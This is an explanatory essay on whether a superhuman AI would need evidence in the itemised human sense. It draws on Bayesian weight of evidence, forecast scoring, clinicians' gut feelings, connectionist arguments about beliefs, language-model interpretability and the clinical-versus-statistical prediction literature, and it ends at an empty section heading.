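# Whether a superhuman AI would need to reason from evidence as people do

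## What is evidence, and what would it be to reason without it?

Evidence is information that makes a claim more or less probable. A fingerprint on a glass is evidence of who held it, and a fossil is evidence of the age of the rock around it. People who defend a conclusion in a courtroom, a laboratory or a hospital usually point to itemised evidence, which means separate pieces that someone can name and weigh. Others can then check each piece and argue about how much it proves.

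Conclusions can also come from statistical aggregation, which combines very many weak signals at once. None of these signals needs a name or would settle anything alone. Modern AI systems reach many of their conclusions more or less this way. Some people therefore expect that a superhuman AI, one that outdoes the best human experts at practically every intellectual task, would have no use for the courtroom style. *The concept of evidence as humanity currently uses it*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, describes the concept as "a bit of a crutch". The usual reply is that any capable agent must still respond to evidence, know how far to trust its own conclusions and meet standards that it shares with others. The disagreement is partly about machines and partly about the word "evidence", which has more than one meaning.

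### What philosophers want evidence to do

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) begins with the mismatch between a forensic expert's idea of evidence and those of several philosophers. For the forensic expert, evidence is a physical object that can be put in a labeled plastic bag. For Bertrand Russell it was sense data, the private contents of present experience; for W. V. Quine, the stimulation of the sense organs; for Timothy Williamson, everything that a person knows. The entry explains the mismatch by saying that people have expected evidence to fill several roles, and that perhaps no single thing could fill them all.

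One role of evidence is to justify beliefs, which means making them reasonable to hold. A lucky guess is true but not justified. Justification depends on a person's total evidence, because new evidence can cancel old evidence. If a man says that his name is Fritz, his word is a reason to believe it. Evidence that he is a pathological liar removes that reason without revealing anything about his real name, and philosophers call it an undercutting defeater. If a credible witness says that his name is Leopold, that is a rebutting defeater, a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. On this view, a rational thinker keeps her beliefs in line with her evidence as it changes. She can be wrong without being unreasonable, since evidence is sometimes misleading. Philosophers have long disputed whether only evidence can justify a belief or whether a reliable method could do so on its own.

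Evidence is also a sign of the truth, as smoke is a sign of fire. Koplik spots, small white spots inside the cheeks, are a sign of measles, and they were one before any doctor noticed the connection. A doctor who sees the spots but has never heard of the connection has evidence of measles in one sense. In another sense she has none, because it would be unreasonable for her to become more confident of measles because of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the first kind indicator evidence, which depends on what reliably goes with what in the world, and the second normative evidence, which gives a particular thinker a reason to believe something. A machine that has learned the correlation from a million patient records but cannot state it is an awkward case between the two. Gardiner (2021), in *Evidence*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, allows that higher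 animals and perhaps robots use evidence to find their way about the world, which is easiest to accept in the indicator sense.

People also use evidence to settle disagreements impartially. Two scientists with rival theories can agree on an experiment and use its result to decide between them, provided that both can inspect it. For this reason Robert Boyle, a founder of the Royal Society, insisted that people witness experiments together. But someone with a headache is surely justified in believing that she has one, and nobody else can examine what justifies her. So even among people, evidence that justifies a belief can be useless for settling an argument. Public evidence doesn't always settle one either. Many philosophers of science hold that two reasonable people can draw different conclusions from the same data because they started with different opinions about what was likely.

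### Evidence in numbers

Bayesians, named after the eighteenth-century clergyman Thomas Bayes, make that last idea exact. They treat probability as a degree of belief, a number between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true) that expresses how confident someone is, or should be, in a claim. An observation E is then evidence for a hypothesis H exactly when H is more probable given E than without it.

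One critic of the definition, the philosopher Peter Achinstein, pointed out that the news that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz has gone swimming raises the probability that he has drowned, yet hardly seems to be evidence that he has. A Bayesian can answer that it is evidence, but extremely weak evidence. This answer is fair, but it requires a way to measure the strength of evidence.

The measure comes most easily through odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 2/3 means odds of 2 to 1. In terms of odds, Bayes' rule for changing one's mind is a single multiplication:

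O(H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × O(H)

On the right, O(H) is the prior odds, the odds before the observation. The fraction in square brackets is the likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 favours the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 means the observation is no evidence either way.

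*Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), works through a screening test for a disease that 0.5% of people have. The test is positive for 99% of people with the disease and 2% of people without it. The prior odds of disease are 0.005 to 0.995, or 1 to 199, and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5. Multiplying the two gives odds of about 1 to 4, a probability of 20%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 10,000 people, about 50 have the disease and nearly all of them test positive, but so do 2% of the 9,950 healthy people, or 199. Although a positive result is strong evidence of disease, only about one in five people who test positive has it.

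The likelihood ratio also corrects the natural mistake of counting whatever fits a claim as evidence for it. How far an observation supports a claim depends on how well the alternatives would have explained it. In another of their examples, taken from a textbook by David MacKay, two people have left blood at the scene of a crime. One trace is type O, which 60% of the local population have, and the other is type AB, which 1% have. A suspect named Oliver has type O. If Oliver was there, the traces have a probability of 0.01, the chance that his unknown companion was type AB. If two strangers left them, the probability is 2 × 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.012, since either stranger could be the one with type AB. The ratio is 0.83, so the blood is slight evidence that Oliver wasn't there, even though his type matches one of the traces. For a suspect with type AB, the ratio would be 50.

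Multiplying many ratios is clumsy, and logarithms turn multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence. The statistician I. J. Good worked with Alan Turing on breaking German ciphers in the Second World War. In *Weight of Evidence* (1985), Good recalls that Turing named the unit a "ban" after the town of Banbury, where a printer made the sheets on which the codebreakers kept their tallies. A tenth of a ban is a deciban, so the weight in decibans is 10 × log₁₀ of the likelihood ratio. In the screening example, the prior odds are −23 decibans and the positive test adds 17. The total is −6 decibans, which is the same odds of 1 to 4 as before.

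Good illustrates such a tally with a die that is either fair or loaded to give a six one time in three. A six is twice as probable if the die is loaded, so each six adds 3 decibans in favour of loading. Any other result is 4/5 as probable, so each one subtracts 1 deciban. Four sixes in ten throws therefore give 12 − 6 = 6 decibans, a factor of about 4 in favour of loading.

Weights of evidence can simply be added only if the pieces are independent given whether the claim is true or false. Throws of a die meet that condition, but two newspaper reports copied from the same agency don't, so adding both would count one piece of evidence twice. Good also judged that a deciban, a likelihood ratio of about 5/4, is roughly the smallest weight people can perceive, though the sum can include arbitrarily small weights.

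### Scoring a degree of belief

Anyone can attach probabilities to their beliefs, but those probabilities may be worthless. Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right. For example, of all the claims they give 80%, 80% turn out true. Calibration can be judged only from a long record of forecasts.

Weather services were the first to need a way to score probability forecasts. Meteorologists had been arguing for more than half a century about how to tell a good forecast from a bad one when Brier, at the United States Weather Bureau, took up the problem in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains how the score now named after him works. An event that happens counts as 1 and an event that does not counts as 0, and the score is the average of the squared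 differences between forecasts and outcomes. If someone gives X a probability of 0.92 and Y a probability of 0.34, and only X happens, the squared differences are 0.0064 and 0.1156, so the score is 0.061. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

The Brier score rewards more than calibration. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21. A colleague who can tell wet days from dry ones with justified confidence gets a better score, much closer to zero. The colleague can do this only if the forecasts vary with something that bears on the weather.

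### How a neural network learns

A neural network, the kind of program behind nearly all current AI, is a very large arithmetic formula. It turns an input, such as the pixels of a scan or the opening words of a sentence, into an output, such as the probability that the scan shows a tumour or a probability for each word that might come next. The formula is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, adds up the products and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. The adjustable numbers are called weights, though they are not in general weights of evidence in Good's sense. They start out random, so the output is useless at first. Training repeats one step an enormous number of times. Each step runs examples through the network, measures the prediction error L, works out how L would change if each weight w changed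 slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces L. In symbols, w becomes w − η × ∂L/∂w, where η is a small number that sets the size of the shift. After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further, for instance by rewarding the answers they prefer, which also works by adjusting the weights.

The procedure never produces a list of facts or reasons. A network that has learned to recognise measles from photographs contains no entry linking spots to the name of the disease. What it has learned is stored in a distributed representation, spread across many weights that each help to store many other things, so changing one weight usually doesn't remove any particular piece of knowledge. A language model can give reasons in words on request, because the text it learned to predict is full of people giving reasons, but those words are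 another output of the formula and not a printout of what the weights contain.

### Four questions in one

Whether a superhuman AI would need evidence as people do is therefore not a single question. At least four stand behind it.

1. Must it hold evidence as separate items?
2. Must it respond to evidence, so that its conclusions change when the evidence changes, and in the right direction?
3. Must it have a concept of evidence, which is the ability to represent something as evidence and to judge its quality, source and independence?
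4. Must it share standards of evidence with others, that is, rules that several parties accept for how much support a claim needs?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the rest, as doctors' hunches illustrate. In *Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children*, Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues (2012) asked family doctors and community paediatricians in Flanders to record, at the end of each consultation, whether they had a feeling that something was wrong "even if the clinician was unsure why". From ordinary clinical assessment, the doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill. Six of these children later went into hospital with a serious infection. The doctors had recorded the feeling for two of those six, and for 44 children who turned out to be fine. The feeling therefore had a likelihood ratio of 25.5, which raises the odds of serious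 infection from about 1:560 to about 1:22. The estimate is imprecise because there were only six cases (95% confidence interval 7.9 to 82).

These doctors were responding to evidence they had not itemised. The feeling came more often when a child was drowsy or did not laugh, when its breathing was abnormal, and above all when the parents thought the illness was different from any the child had had before. Other studies give less support to hunches. *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, on general practitioners' sense of alarm about cancer and other serious diseases, puts the likelihood ratio at only 2.8. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions*, which covers 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England, reports no association between gut feeling and a return visit after adjusting for other factors.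 In that setting, the hunch may have been little more than a quick summary of signs the doctor could have listed.

A list of the evidence is harder to imagine for mammograms. *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer* (Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment in which 23 breast specialists saw 200 images for half a second each and rated how abnormal each one looked. Their score was how often a cancer patient's image would get a higher rating than a healthy woman's, so guessing would score 0.5. The median reader scored about 0.81 on images that contained a cancer, and about 0.65 on images of the patient's other breast, which looked normal and had no lesion to point to.

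*Finding cancer in mammograms* (Carrigan, Wardle and Rich, 2018) gives a reason for caution about the first of those figures. When its 12 expert readers glimpsed a mass, they usually knew roughly where it was, so they did have something to point to. This objection does not apply to breasts that look normal. *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk* (Raat, Farr and colleagues, 2021) found the effect again, weak but above chance.

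A doctor needs the concept of evidence when she asks whether to trust her hunch. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend that she fully examine the child again and seek advice from someone more experienced. The more experienced doctor may not be able to see what she saw, but can treat her hunch as a piece of evidence, with a likelihood ratio that a study can measure, even though she didn't reach it from separate pieces of evidence. How large that ratio must be before a child goes to hospital depends on a shared standard, which one doctor's diagnostic skill cannot supply, however great it is.

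The concept of evidence may also exist where no one has agreed on a standard. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) gave chimpanzees conflicting evidence about where a reward was. The chimpanzees kept their first belief when the evidence against it was weaker than the evidence for it, and gave it up when the evidence against it was stronger. The researchers conclude that the chimpanzees represented the evidence explicitly and weighed it. Someone can have both the concept and a standard and still not respond to the evidence. For example, a juror might recite the standard of proof and explain correctly why the main witness is unreliable, but convict because she dislikes the defendant's face.

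## Why might a superhuman AI have no use for separate pieces of evidence?

People may divide evidence into separate pieces only because they can keep just a few considerations in mind at once and have learned to distrust conclusions that rest on a feeling. A system with neither problem might go straight from everything it had observed to a conclusion, without forming the separate pieces that a lawyer or a scientist would ask to see.

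### Intuition that needs no correcting

*The concept of evidence as humanity currently uses it*, a LessWrong post of a few paragraphs presented as a passing thought from a slow day at work, calls the human concept of evidence a crutch and contains most of the argument. It starts from the claim that knowing is "an entirely intuitive process", in which the brain gathers information and runs it through layers of pattern recognition, and any tallying happens far below awareness. For example, someone who recognises a friend's voice on the telephone has not gone through a list of its features, and would struggle to write one.

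Science, on this account, works largely by discarding information. An experimenter relies on a few controlled variables and ignores everything else she has noticed, because she trusts those variables more than her intuition. The writer thinks this is sensible, since human intuitions are good for tribal politics and escaping tigers. The post doesn't state the next step in the argument, which is that an AI trained on millions of patient records would have intuitions that fit medicine. It would then have less reason to overrule them and could keep the information that the experimenter discards.

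There may be a great deal of it to keep. The post's example is diagnosis. People who wear a certain colour of shirt, or have a certain colour of eyes, or belong to a certain combination of age, gender and race, may be slightly more likely to have a disease. Such facts make no convincing story, and nobody would write them into a diagnostic manual. (Patients could also game a manual that contained them, as the writer points out.)

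Many weak pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence. Suppose that 50.25% of people with a disease show some sign, and 49.75% of people without it do. Finding the sign multiplies the odds of disease by 1.01, and not finding it divides them by 1.01. That is about 0.04 decibans either way, far below the smallest weight that Good thought people could perceive. With 100,000 such signs, a typical patient with the disease has 50,250 and lacks 49,750. That surplus of 500 multiplies the odds by about 150, three times as much as the positive screening test described earlier. This calculation assumes that the signs are independent, which real ones seldom are. Even so, a doctor who listed only the strongest few signs could miss nearly all of the evidence.

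The claim about science is the weakest part of the argument. Experimenters control variables partly because they distrust their intuition, but also to find out what causes what. If doctors decide by coin toss who gets a drug, they can learn something from the outcome that they couldn't learn from records of who happened to take it, at least without further assumptions. A superhuman AI trying to find out whether the drug works would have the same reason to run the trial, however good its intuitions were.

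### A game that looked even

The post's other example is OpenAI Five, a system OpenAI built to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. Before play begins, each team chooses its characters. According to the post, the system estimated from these choices alone that it had a 96% chance of winning, and its programmers had no idea why.

OpenAI (2018) gives the figure as 95% in its own account of the match. Engineers had added an output to the network that predicted the winner from the current state of the game. To rate a choice of heroes, they gave the network an invented opening frame containing those heroes. They did this for all 11 million possible match-ups and wrote a search program that used the predictions to choose heroes. Human observers thought the first match-up was about even, but OpenAI Five won in under 22 minutes, when an evenly matched game usually takes 45. Its predicted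 chance of winning the second game was 76.2%, and it won again. It lost the third game, for which the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for it and the predicted chance was 2.9%.

Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.02, which is nearly perfect, but three games are far too few to establish calibration, and the forecaster was also one of the players. The system was also not yet better than the best humans, although the post says it was. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) records two defeats by stronger players later the same month. The system later beat the world champions, OG, twice in a row. *The OpenAI Five* describes the crowd laughing when one of the bots announced, midway through the first game, that its chance of winning was above 95%. The commentators did not see such a lead either and called the game even.

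The humans lacked an explanation for the network's prediction. The post's example of a human explanation is that a team has "a lot of poke" (ways to do damage from a distance) and matches up well against its opponents, and the writer thinks the human concept of evidence can't handle much more complexity than that. But the network's input was ten separate items, the named heroes. Anyone with access to the network could swap one hero for another and see how much the prediction changed. The results would not make a short list, because the value of each hero depends on the other nine. OpenAI Five is therefore an example of evidence that is too interdependent to explain briefly but still has separate parts.

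### Looking for a belief in a network

The philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) had already made a more careful argument of this kind in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*. They argued that if human memory turned out to work like certain neural networks, there would be no such things as beliefs, just as there turned out to be no witches and no caloric, the fluid that scientists once thought was heat. They did not claim that memory does work that way.

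Ordinary talk about beliefs relies on an assumption called propositional modularity, which is that beliefs are states with a definite content, that a person can gain or lose them more or less one at a time, and that each can separately cause other beliefs and actions. For example, Henry wakes from a nap having forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator. In another example, a butler tells Inspector Clouseau that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, so he concludes that the butler is lying. Either belief would have been enough to reach that conclusion. We ordinarily assume that there is a fact about whether Clouseau used one, the other or both, and anyone who asks him for his evidence is asking for that fact.

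To show how a system could lack such facts, Ramsey and colleagues built two small networks. Network A had 16 input units, four units in a hidden middle layer and one output unit. They coded each sentence as 16 digits. "Dogs have fur", for example, became 11000011 00001111, where the first eight digits stand for dogs and the last eight for fur. They trained the network on ten true propositions, such as "Fish have gills", and six false ones, such as "Cats have fins", until its output was above 0.9 for every true proposition and below 0.1 for every false one. The trained network also gave the right answers for "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not among the 16.

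A network of that shape has 68 connection weights and five other adjustable numbers, called biases. Ramsey and colleagues could find no group of these numbers that stood for the belief that dogs have fur, because the representation is distributed, meaning that different propositions are stored in the same numbers. In a "semantic network", an older model of memory drawn as labelled points and links, each proposition has its own point, so a researcher can add or erase one without changing the rest. Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B on the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". Its weights and biases differed from Network A's throughout, and none of the differences could be picked out as the belief about fish.

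They concluded that it "simply makes no sense" to ask whether a particular belief contributed to one of the network's answers. For example, they held that there is no fact about whether its answer that cats have legs rests on the proposition that dogs have legs or on the proposition that cats have paws, both of which were in the training set.

The overlap within Network A is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two networks. The comparison shows less than it seems to, because networks that start from different random weights usually end up different throughout, even if they learn exactly the same propositions. A better test would be to teach Network A one more proposition and see what changed.

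Even so, Ramsey and colleagues admitted that the network might still store each sentence separately in some hidden way. A computer may scatter the parts of a sentence across its memory so that nobody could find it by looking, yet someone who understood the system could erase that sentence and no other. They had no proof that networks don't do something similar, and they conceded that finding such a code would seriously undermine their argument. One candidate was the pattern of activity in the hidden units, which for "Dogs have fur" was 21, 75, 73, 12. They rejected it because the pattern exists only while the network is processing the sentence, whereas people believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it. The network's tendency to produce the pattern does last, but they could see no way to separate one such tendency from another, or to tell when one was active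 and another was not.

### A cause need not be a separate part

The philosopher Andy Clark proposed a way to tell which belief caused an action without finding that belief in the brain or the network. Stich, one of the three authors Clark was answering, describes the proposal and objects to it in *Do True Believers Exist?*. According to Clark, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. For example, someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 would not have called if she hadn't believed there had been a crash, but she would have called even if she hadn't believed that cats have fur.

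Stich objects that people often have more than one sufficient reason. Suppose Clouseau actually relied on his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion, so Clark's test would wrongly imply that the train belief played no role. The objection is sound, but the same problem arises outside networks. If a second gunman was ready to fire, the victim would have died even without the first shot, but the first shot still killed him. Detectives deal with such cases by examining what happened between the cause and the effect. To do the same for a belief, a researcher would have to recognise that belief inside the system.

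A separate piece of evidence need not have a place of its own in the network. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that many networks have no separate part for each proposition. Ramsey and colleagues infer that the representation of a proposition therefore plays no causal role, but Egan replies that a representation spread across the whole network can still play one. She compares beliefs with genes. A gene may be a distinct unit in genetics even if the molecules that compose it are not a distinct unit in biochemistry. Her example, the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, is a poor one because its chemistry is unusually simple, with a mutation that changes a single letter of DNA. She also cites a simple network, described by Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel, in which a single representation can be added or deleted even though the storage is distributed.

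Stich himself came to doubt the original conclusion, for another reason. People were wrong about the planets for centuries, yet the planets existed, so beliefs could exist even though common sense may be wrong about many of their features. He suspects that nothing settles how wrong a theory can be before the things it describes count as unreal. If so, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false. The question about evidence requires only that some information inside a system makes an identifiable difference to its conclusions, so it doesn't depend on whether beliefs exist.

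### What researchers can find in language models

Critics of the 1990 argument doubted that such networks could ever hold thousands of propositions, or take in a single new one as easily as Henry does when someone tells him where his keys are. Language models can do both. A user can type that the keys are in the refrigerator and ask about them a moment later. The sentence becomes part of the input without changing the model's weights, and if the user deletes it, the answer changes. A language model therefore has itemised evidence whenever its input contains separate pieces of evidence.

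Knowledge stored in the weights is harder to pick apart. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a test for whether an internal state R represents some feature z. The state must carry information about the feature, in the sense that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other:

I(R, z) = H(R) − H(R | z) > 0

Here H is entropy, the average surprise at learning the value of something. Almost everything carries a little information about almost everything else, so a state must meet three further conditions to count as a representation. The system must be able to use the information, using it must make possible behaviour that holds up when circumstances change slightly, and the state must be part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour. A map of Toronto qualifies if someone uses it to find her way, but not if she can only use it to mop up spilled milk. Researchers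 test for representations by altering the state and checking whether the behaviour changes as they would expect from its supposed content. Yetman argues that language models have representations of this kind and are not merely looking up memorised text, but takes no position on whether they have beliefs.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, made such an alteration. They had a model name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and found activity inside it that represented Texas. When they replaced this with the activity for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the model had two ways to reach its answer, somewhat as Clouseau did. Ramsey and colleagues asked which belief led Clouseau to his conclusion on one occasion, so passing activity is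 the right thing to examine, even though they could object that it is not a lasting belief. Researchers can't yet do this for most of the information in a model, and some of it may never be so neatly separable.

Some cognitive scientists doubt that networks reliably form reusable pieces. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) defends an argument from 1988. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John". A system that builds thoughts out of symbols has this ability by default, because the same pieces fit together in either order, but a network isn't guaranteed to have it. Goodale and Mascarenhas examined a network that was supposed to have answered this argument, which other researchers had trained to translate made-up words into rows of coloured discs. It struggled with rules only slightly different from those it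 had trained on.

We can learn little about the abilities of the largest models from a small model with a toy language. But the underlying argument does count against the idea that thinking in separate pieces is a crutch for poor memory and unreliable intuitions. An investigator who could understand that the butler had accused the maid, but not that the maid had accused the butler, would be worse at the job. Thinking in pieces it can recombine is useful to any system that meets new situations, even one with a good memory and reliable intuitions.

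### Evidence bears on many beliefs at once

Even in human reasoning, separate pieces of evidence are an idealisation. Quine argued in 1951 that observations test a whole body of belief, so someone who gets a surprise can choose which part to give up. When the planet Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers kept Newton's theory of gravity and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They found Neptune in 1846. They tried the same explanation when Mercury strayed too, but no such planet existed, and Einstein's theory eventually replaced Newton's.

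The same thing happens with likelihood ratios. The ratio of 49.5 for the positive screening test assumed that the laboratory was working properly. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a contaminated batch of chemicals is making every sample test positive. The probability of a positive result is then 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1, or 0.991, for someone with the disease, and 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1, or 0.118, for someone without it. The ratio falls to 8.4, and the probability that a patient who tests positive has the disease falls from 20% to 4%. A suspicion about the laboratory has made the same test result much weaker evidence.

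An item of evidence thus has no fixed weight of its own, which favours a system that can take everything into account at once. A person who gives each item on a short list a fixed weight and adds them up will sometimes get the wrong total. But Quine's point is about how evidence bears on beliefs, not how a mind should store either of them, and it even gives a reason to keep some items separate. A doctor who suspects that the chemicals used in a test were faulty can have the sample tested again with a fresh batch, but only because she has kept the test result distinct from her other reasons for thinking the patient was ill.

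### Brains are networks too

Distributed storage doesn't prevent a system from considering pieces of evidence separately, since people can do so. The brain also spreads information over large numbers of cells, and Egan presumes that no separate structure in it corresponds to a single belief, but jurors can still consider exhibits one at a time.

Ramsey and colleagues can partly defend their argument because it covers only networks that describe thinking itself, not the machinery underneath it. A brain could be a tangle of connections at the level of cells and still hold separate beliefs at the level that psychologists study. But the same could be true of an AI, and if distributed storage made separate beliefs impossible in an AI, it would make them impossible in a brain too. Either way, the argument doesn't reveal a difference between people and machines. The LessWrong post doesn't claim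 one at this point, since it counts human brains among the neural networks that can't easily explain what they know.

Any difference would have to come from how many signals a system can combine and how well its training has prepared it to combine them. A superhuman AI could be far ahead of any person in both, and the long record of statistical prediction gives some idea of how much that would help. It could then reach many conclusions for which no short list of reasons would be adequate. But this is a claim about the form in which a system holds its evidence, while the post's conclusion is about the concept of evidence. An AI that had absorbed a million patient records without keeping any of them as a separate piece of evidence could still have reason to check whether one hospital's records were wrong.

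So the argument shows at most that a capable system need not store its evidence as separate items. It may still use separate items when it needs them, as people do. For example, the codebreakers who worked with Turing kept their tallies on sheets of paper, even though their brains stored information in a distributed way.

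## When do statistical predictions beat human judgment based on stated reasons?

People have compared predictions by formula with predictions by experts for almost a century. In 1928 the Illinois parole board published the sociologist Ernest Burgess's study of 3,000 released prisoners. He took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as the type of crime and the number of earlier offences, and counted how many of them experts considered favourable or unfavourable. Three prison psychiatrists also predicted who would succeed on parole. Their predictions were slightly more accurate than the count for successes but much less accurate for failures, and they left many cases undecided.

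In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gathered about 20 studies that compared the two methods. He called a prediction clinical if a person combined the information in her head, and statistical if a fixed rule combined it. Both methods could use the same information, including an expert's own impressions of a patient. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the rule did at least as well as the experts in every one of those studies, although many of the rules were crude.

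In one study, college counsellors predicted the grades of new students. They had interviewed each student and had many test results and an eight-page form covering topics like hobbies and siblings. A formula that used only an aptitude score and the student's school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men. In another study, a 30-item scale predicted how 343 patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. The scale was right for roughly 81% of the patients and the psychiatrists for about 45%, even though many of the scale's items were vague clinical impressions.

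In a 1989 article in *Science*, Meehl and two other psychologists, Robyn Dawes and David Faust, pointed to nearly 100 studies. One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's work on a personality questionnaire that psychologists used to tell neurosis from psychosis. Goldberg's rule was to add three of a patient's scores, subtract two others and diagnose psychosis if the result was 45 or more. It was right 70% of the time. The 29 judges he compared it with averaged 62%, and the best reached 67%.

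In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues published the fullest count, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, which covers 136 studies of health and human behaviour. In an earlier summary of the results, Grove and Meehl counted a win only if the gap was at least about as large as the one between 50% and 60% correct. By that measure, the formula won 64 studies (47%), the experts won 8 (6%) and the other 64 (47%) were ties. Depending on the method of analysis, the formulas won between 33% and 47% of studies and the experts between 6% and 16%. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate.

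Experts therefore often match a formula but seldom beat it. Even this record overstates their skill, because in most of the studies they had information that the formula lacked, and the formula never had information that they lacked. Grove and Meehl hoped to find areas in which experts excel, but the eight studies in which experts beat the formula had no obvious feature in common.

### Why the formulas win

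A formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, and a person may not. Suppose a judge has exactly the right formula in her head, but her answers also vary at random from case to case. The correlation between her predictions and the outcomes is then

r(judge) = r(formula) × s / √(s² + e²)

where s is the spread of the formula's predictions and e is the spread of her random variation. If the two spreads are equal and the formula's correlation is 0.30, hers is 0.30/√2, or 0.21. She has lost nearly a third of the formula's predictive power without misunderstanding any of the evidence.

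*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes a way to split an expert's judgments into three parts: random variation, a part that a simple weighted sum of the facts can reproduce, and a consistent remainder. The remainder presumably contains the expert's intuitions about how the facts fit together. Researchers have consistently found that only the weighted-sum part is related to what happens. This is evidence against the idea that experienced people sense subtle patterns that a formula misses, at least when the facts can be coded as numbers.

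Formulas can also give each fact the right weight, which a statistician can work out from past cases. But in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes presents evidence that formulas beat expert intuition even if all their weights are equal or guessed. Properly weighted formulas did better still in the studies that Grove and Meehl reviewed. Experts can see the relevant evidence and still fail to combine it, as an experiment on Hodgkin's disease, then a fatal cancer, showed. Pathologists rated nine features of each patient's biopsy and then gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long patients lived, but a formula that combined their nine ratings predicted survival modestly well.

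Vivid details make it harder to combine evidence. In Pennsylvania in 1977 and 1978, parole interviewers met 1,035 prisoners and rated how well each would do after release. About a quarter of those released failed within a year, for instance by committing a crime or absconding, but none of the interviewers' ratings predicted which ones (the highest correlation was 0.06). Three facts from the files predicted failure weakly, with a correlation of 0.22: the type of offence, the number of convictions and the number of times the prisoner had recently broken prison rules. The interviewers had access to these facts too.

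Dawes tested the appeal of such details on his own colleagues. Psychologists at the University of Oregon had agreed to reject applicants for graduate study automatically if their grades and test scores fell below a certain level. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above that level, but he secretly included any below it who seemed to have a special strength. Nobody noticed, and the committee rated none of them highly enough to have a chance of admission. Every applicant below the line with an unusual strength had a counterpart above it with a comparable one. Someone who had read only the lower-scoring applicant's file might have thought that strength was a good reason to make an exception.

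### One fact that overrides the formula

Meehl also saw that a sensible person would sometimes ignore a formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, based on factors such as his age and how introverted he is. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg, so he probably won't go.

The equation predicts a cinema visit with odds of 9 to 1 in favor. Suppose a newly broken leg is a thousand times less common among people who go to the cinema that evening than among people who don't. For someone who has just broken a leg, the odds fall to 9 to 1,000, a probability of less than 1%. The equation leaves out broken legs because hardly anyone in the sociologist's data had just broken one. But people don't need data on cinema visits to know that a newly broken leg makes going much less likely.

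Experts who can overrule a formula in exceptional cases, like the broken leg, treat too many cases as exceptional. Goldberg gave some of his judges his rule's answer for each patient, told them how accurate the rule was and let them depart from it. Their diagnoses improved, but every one of them would have done better by always following the rule. Later researchers ran a similar test with baseball. They told people, correctly, that when two players were candidates for an annual award, the one whose team finished higher had won it 70% of the time. Baseball experts did worse than people who knew little about the game, apparently because they used the rule less often. Both groups would have done better by always using it.

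Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that experts who can overrule a formula make more wrong corrections than right ones. They thought more cautious experts might outperform the formula, but nobody had tested this properly. In 1993, they still described the number of settings studied as small.

If a formula is right about a yes-or-no question 70% of the time, the odds that it is wrong in a given case are 3 to 7. Overruling it makes sense only if something about the case raises those odds above even. That takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of more than 7/3, meaning it is more than about 2.3 times as likely to appear when the formula is wrong as when it is right. For a formula that is right 90% of the time, the ratio must be more than 9. Experts therefore need stronger reasons to overrule more accurate formulas.

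Experts sometimes predict better than a formula because they have information it lacks. Hospital doctors who had examined their intensive-care patients predicted survival better than APACHE-II, a scoring system that used less information. A later version, APACHE-III, did better than the doctors. Dawes and colleagues argue that whenever extra information gives an expert the advantage, someone could add that information to the formula. A doctor's unusual observation that now seems to justify overriding the formula can become one of its variables once enough people have recorded it.

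### Weather models that learn from the past

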